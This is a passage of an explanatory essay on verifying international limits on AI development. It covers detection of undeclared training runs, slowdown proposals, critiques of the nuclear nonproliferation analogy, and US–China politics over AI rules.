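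In 1963 negotiators disagreed about the number of inspections without having settled what an inspection involved. Daley wants the parties to an AI treaty to decide such questions early. They would set the smallest undeclared training run that monitors must be able to detect, how likely detection must be and how quickly it must happen. They would also agree on how to count a run split between several sites, and on penalties such as closer inspection or loss of access to the other side's market.

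Discovering a banned training run before it ends is especially important because a developer can copy the finished model. Suppose monitors have a constant chance each day of discovering a banned run, and a 90% chance of discovering a 29-day run before it ends. If training efficiency triples in a year, the same chips can produce an equivalent model in less than ten days. Even if the monitors work as well as they did when the treaty was signed, the chance of discovering the run in time falls to 54%, and to 23% after another year of the same progress.

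An early standard can also lock in the wrong measure. The 1972 missile agreement limited launchers, which satellites could count, but both sides then put more warheads on each missile. Daley defends training compute as a measure for now because large training runs need many chips, a lot of electricity and coordination. He doesn't think it will remain suitable, since models can gain abilities by computing for longer on each question, without new training.

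Negotiators could ask a technical body to review the measure at fixed intervals. Governments would still argue about changes to the measure, particularly if one side expected to lose from them, but they would have an agreed time and method for doing so.

IFP suggests that governments specify which automated research activities are likely to cause severe risks, and restrict them only if developers pass a defined threshold. People who expect fast progress and people who doubt it could both support this rule, because the doubters would expect it never to apply. But a company close to the threshold would have a strong reason to dispute the measurement.

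Opponents could also keep raising new ways to cheat, as they did with cavities. Daley wants researchers to test proposed evasion methods under assumptions agreed beforehand, with disclosed funding and independent replication. This would help separate serious weaknesses from remote possibilities, though it could not force anyone to accept a treaty.

### Slowing AI to give the tools time

Slowing AI development would give engineers more time to build verification tools. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks, if developers used the time for safety work. AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues)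 proposes halting dangerous advances while keeping access to current, safe applications.

In the earlier model of lateness, the value a tool keeps is the share of spread it can still prevent multiplied by the chance that the policy window is still open. After three years, that chance is 59%. If the preventable share halves every year, 12.5% is left by then, and the tool keeps about 7% of its value. If a slowdown stretched the time it takes to halve from one year to two, about 35% would be left and the tool would keep 21% of its value, nearly three times as much, without arriving any sooner.

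But countries would need a way to verify the slowdown itself. The nuclear moratorium of 1958–61 had no inspectors, and the test series that Soviet scientists prepared during it hardened the American position for years. An AI slowdown that ended the same way could leave governments less willing to try again.

A simple slowdown might need only basic verification tools. One option from AI Futures Project is a temporary rule that companies use all their compute to run models for outside customers. Auditors could check this more easily than a rule that permits some kinds of research and forbids others. But it would leave the people developing monitors with fewer real training runs to study, so governments might want to allow a few under joint observation.

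### Is nonproliferation the wrong model?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues against copying nuclear institutions at all. AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is in weapons. AI also needs no ingredient as scarce as the plutonium or enriched uranium in a nuclear weapon. Finally, AI becomes more useful gradually, whereas a country's first nuclear weapon changes its strategic position at once.

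The essay describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only when its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Advanced chips nearly meet that condition, but smugglers have taken them to China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. The essay argues that effort spent on an "IAEA for AI" would be better spent on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

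These arguments are strong against expecting governments to keep AI away from everyone else, but weaker against a comparison with a test ban, because a test ban restricts countries that already have the technology. The United States and China could agree to limit their largest training runs without controlling every use of AI or preventing other countries from developing it. Daley similarly draws on arms control for methods of studying observation, secrecy and acceptable doubt, but warns that the strategic situation may be quite different.

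Verification is still difficult because AI improves gradually, as the essay points out. Monitors have to enforce a line that negotiators have drawn on a continuous scale, whereas seismologists looked for a distinct event. Chip tracking will also work for only a limited time, because it depends on there being few suppliers. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it wanted to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, there may still be time to build a registry around today's few suppliers.

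### Would the rules favour one rival?

Chinese critics suspect that proposals to slow AI are meant to preserve the American lead. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and keep an American monopoly. There is some evidence for this suspicion in the proposals, since Amodei wants to cooperate with China while keeping export controls, and IFP wants joint preparation for verification while the United States extends its lead.

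IFP says a larger lead would give the United States more time and leverage to manage the risks. That may be true for American policy, but the argument gives China little reason to accept a limit that would keep it behind. India's objections to the "unequal" test ban show how long such a complaint can last, even when a government has other reasons to stay out of the treaty.

The New Indian Express describes a two-player race model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. According to the article, this outcome ends when the laggard becomes more worried about catastrophe, but not when its chip supply is cut. The article concludes that Amodei should have said more about sharing incident data with Beijing and less about chips.

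Limits would not necessarily favour the leader, though. Daley points out that a trailing country may welcome early warning of its rival's training runs. The leader has less reason to join if it expects its advantage to become permanent. A credible agreement would have to give both sides something, perhaps by combining equal inspection rights with access to chips for declared uses.

### Tools without political will

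Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Better monitors would not answer that objection. Daley accepts that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint, and his proposals assume that both governments already have one.

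Trump and Xi did agree that day that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. He said rivalry over AI would not affect this agreement, AsiaOne reports. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Neither account explains how one country could check whether a person had approved the other's military action. The agreement is therefore closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, which began without inspectors, than to the test ban.

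Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Those restrictions might make Beijing less willing to open its own data centres to verification, even if the incident channel works well.

The case for preparing anyway is that political will can change faster than technology. The Cuban missile crisis ended in October 1962, and within two months Khrushchev was again offering inspections on Soviet territory. Seismologists could not have built a better monitoring system in that time. According to the AI Frontiers essay on inspections, unemployment, weapons in the hands of terrorists or loss of control over AI could create similar pressure for a slowdown.
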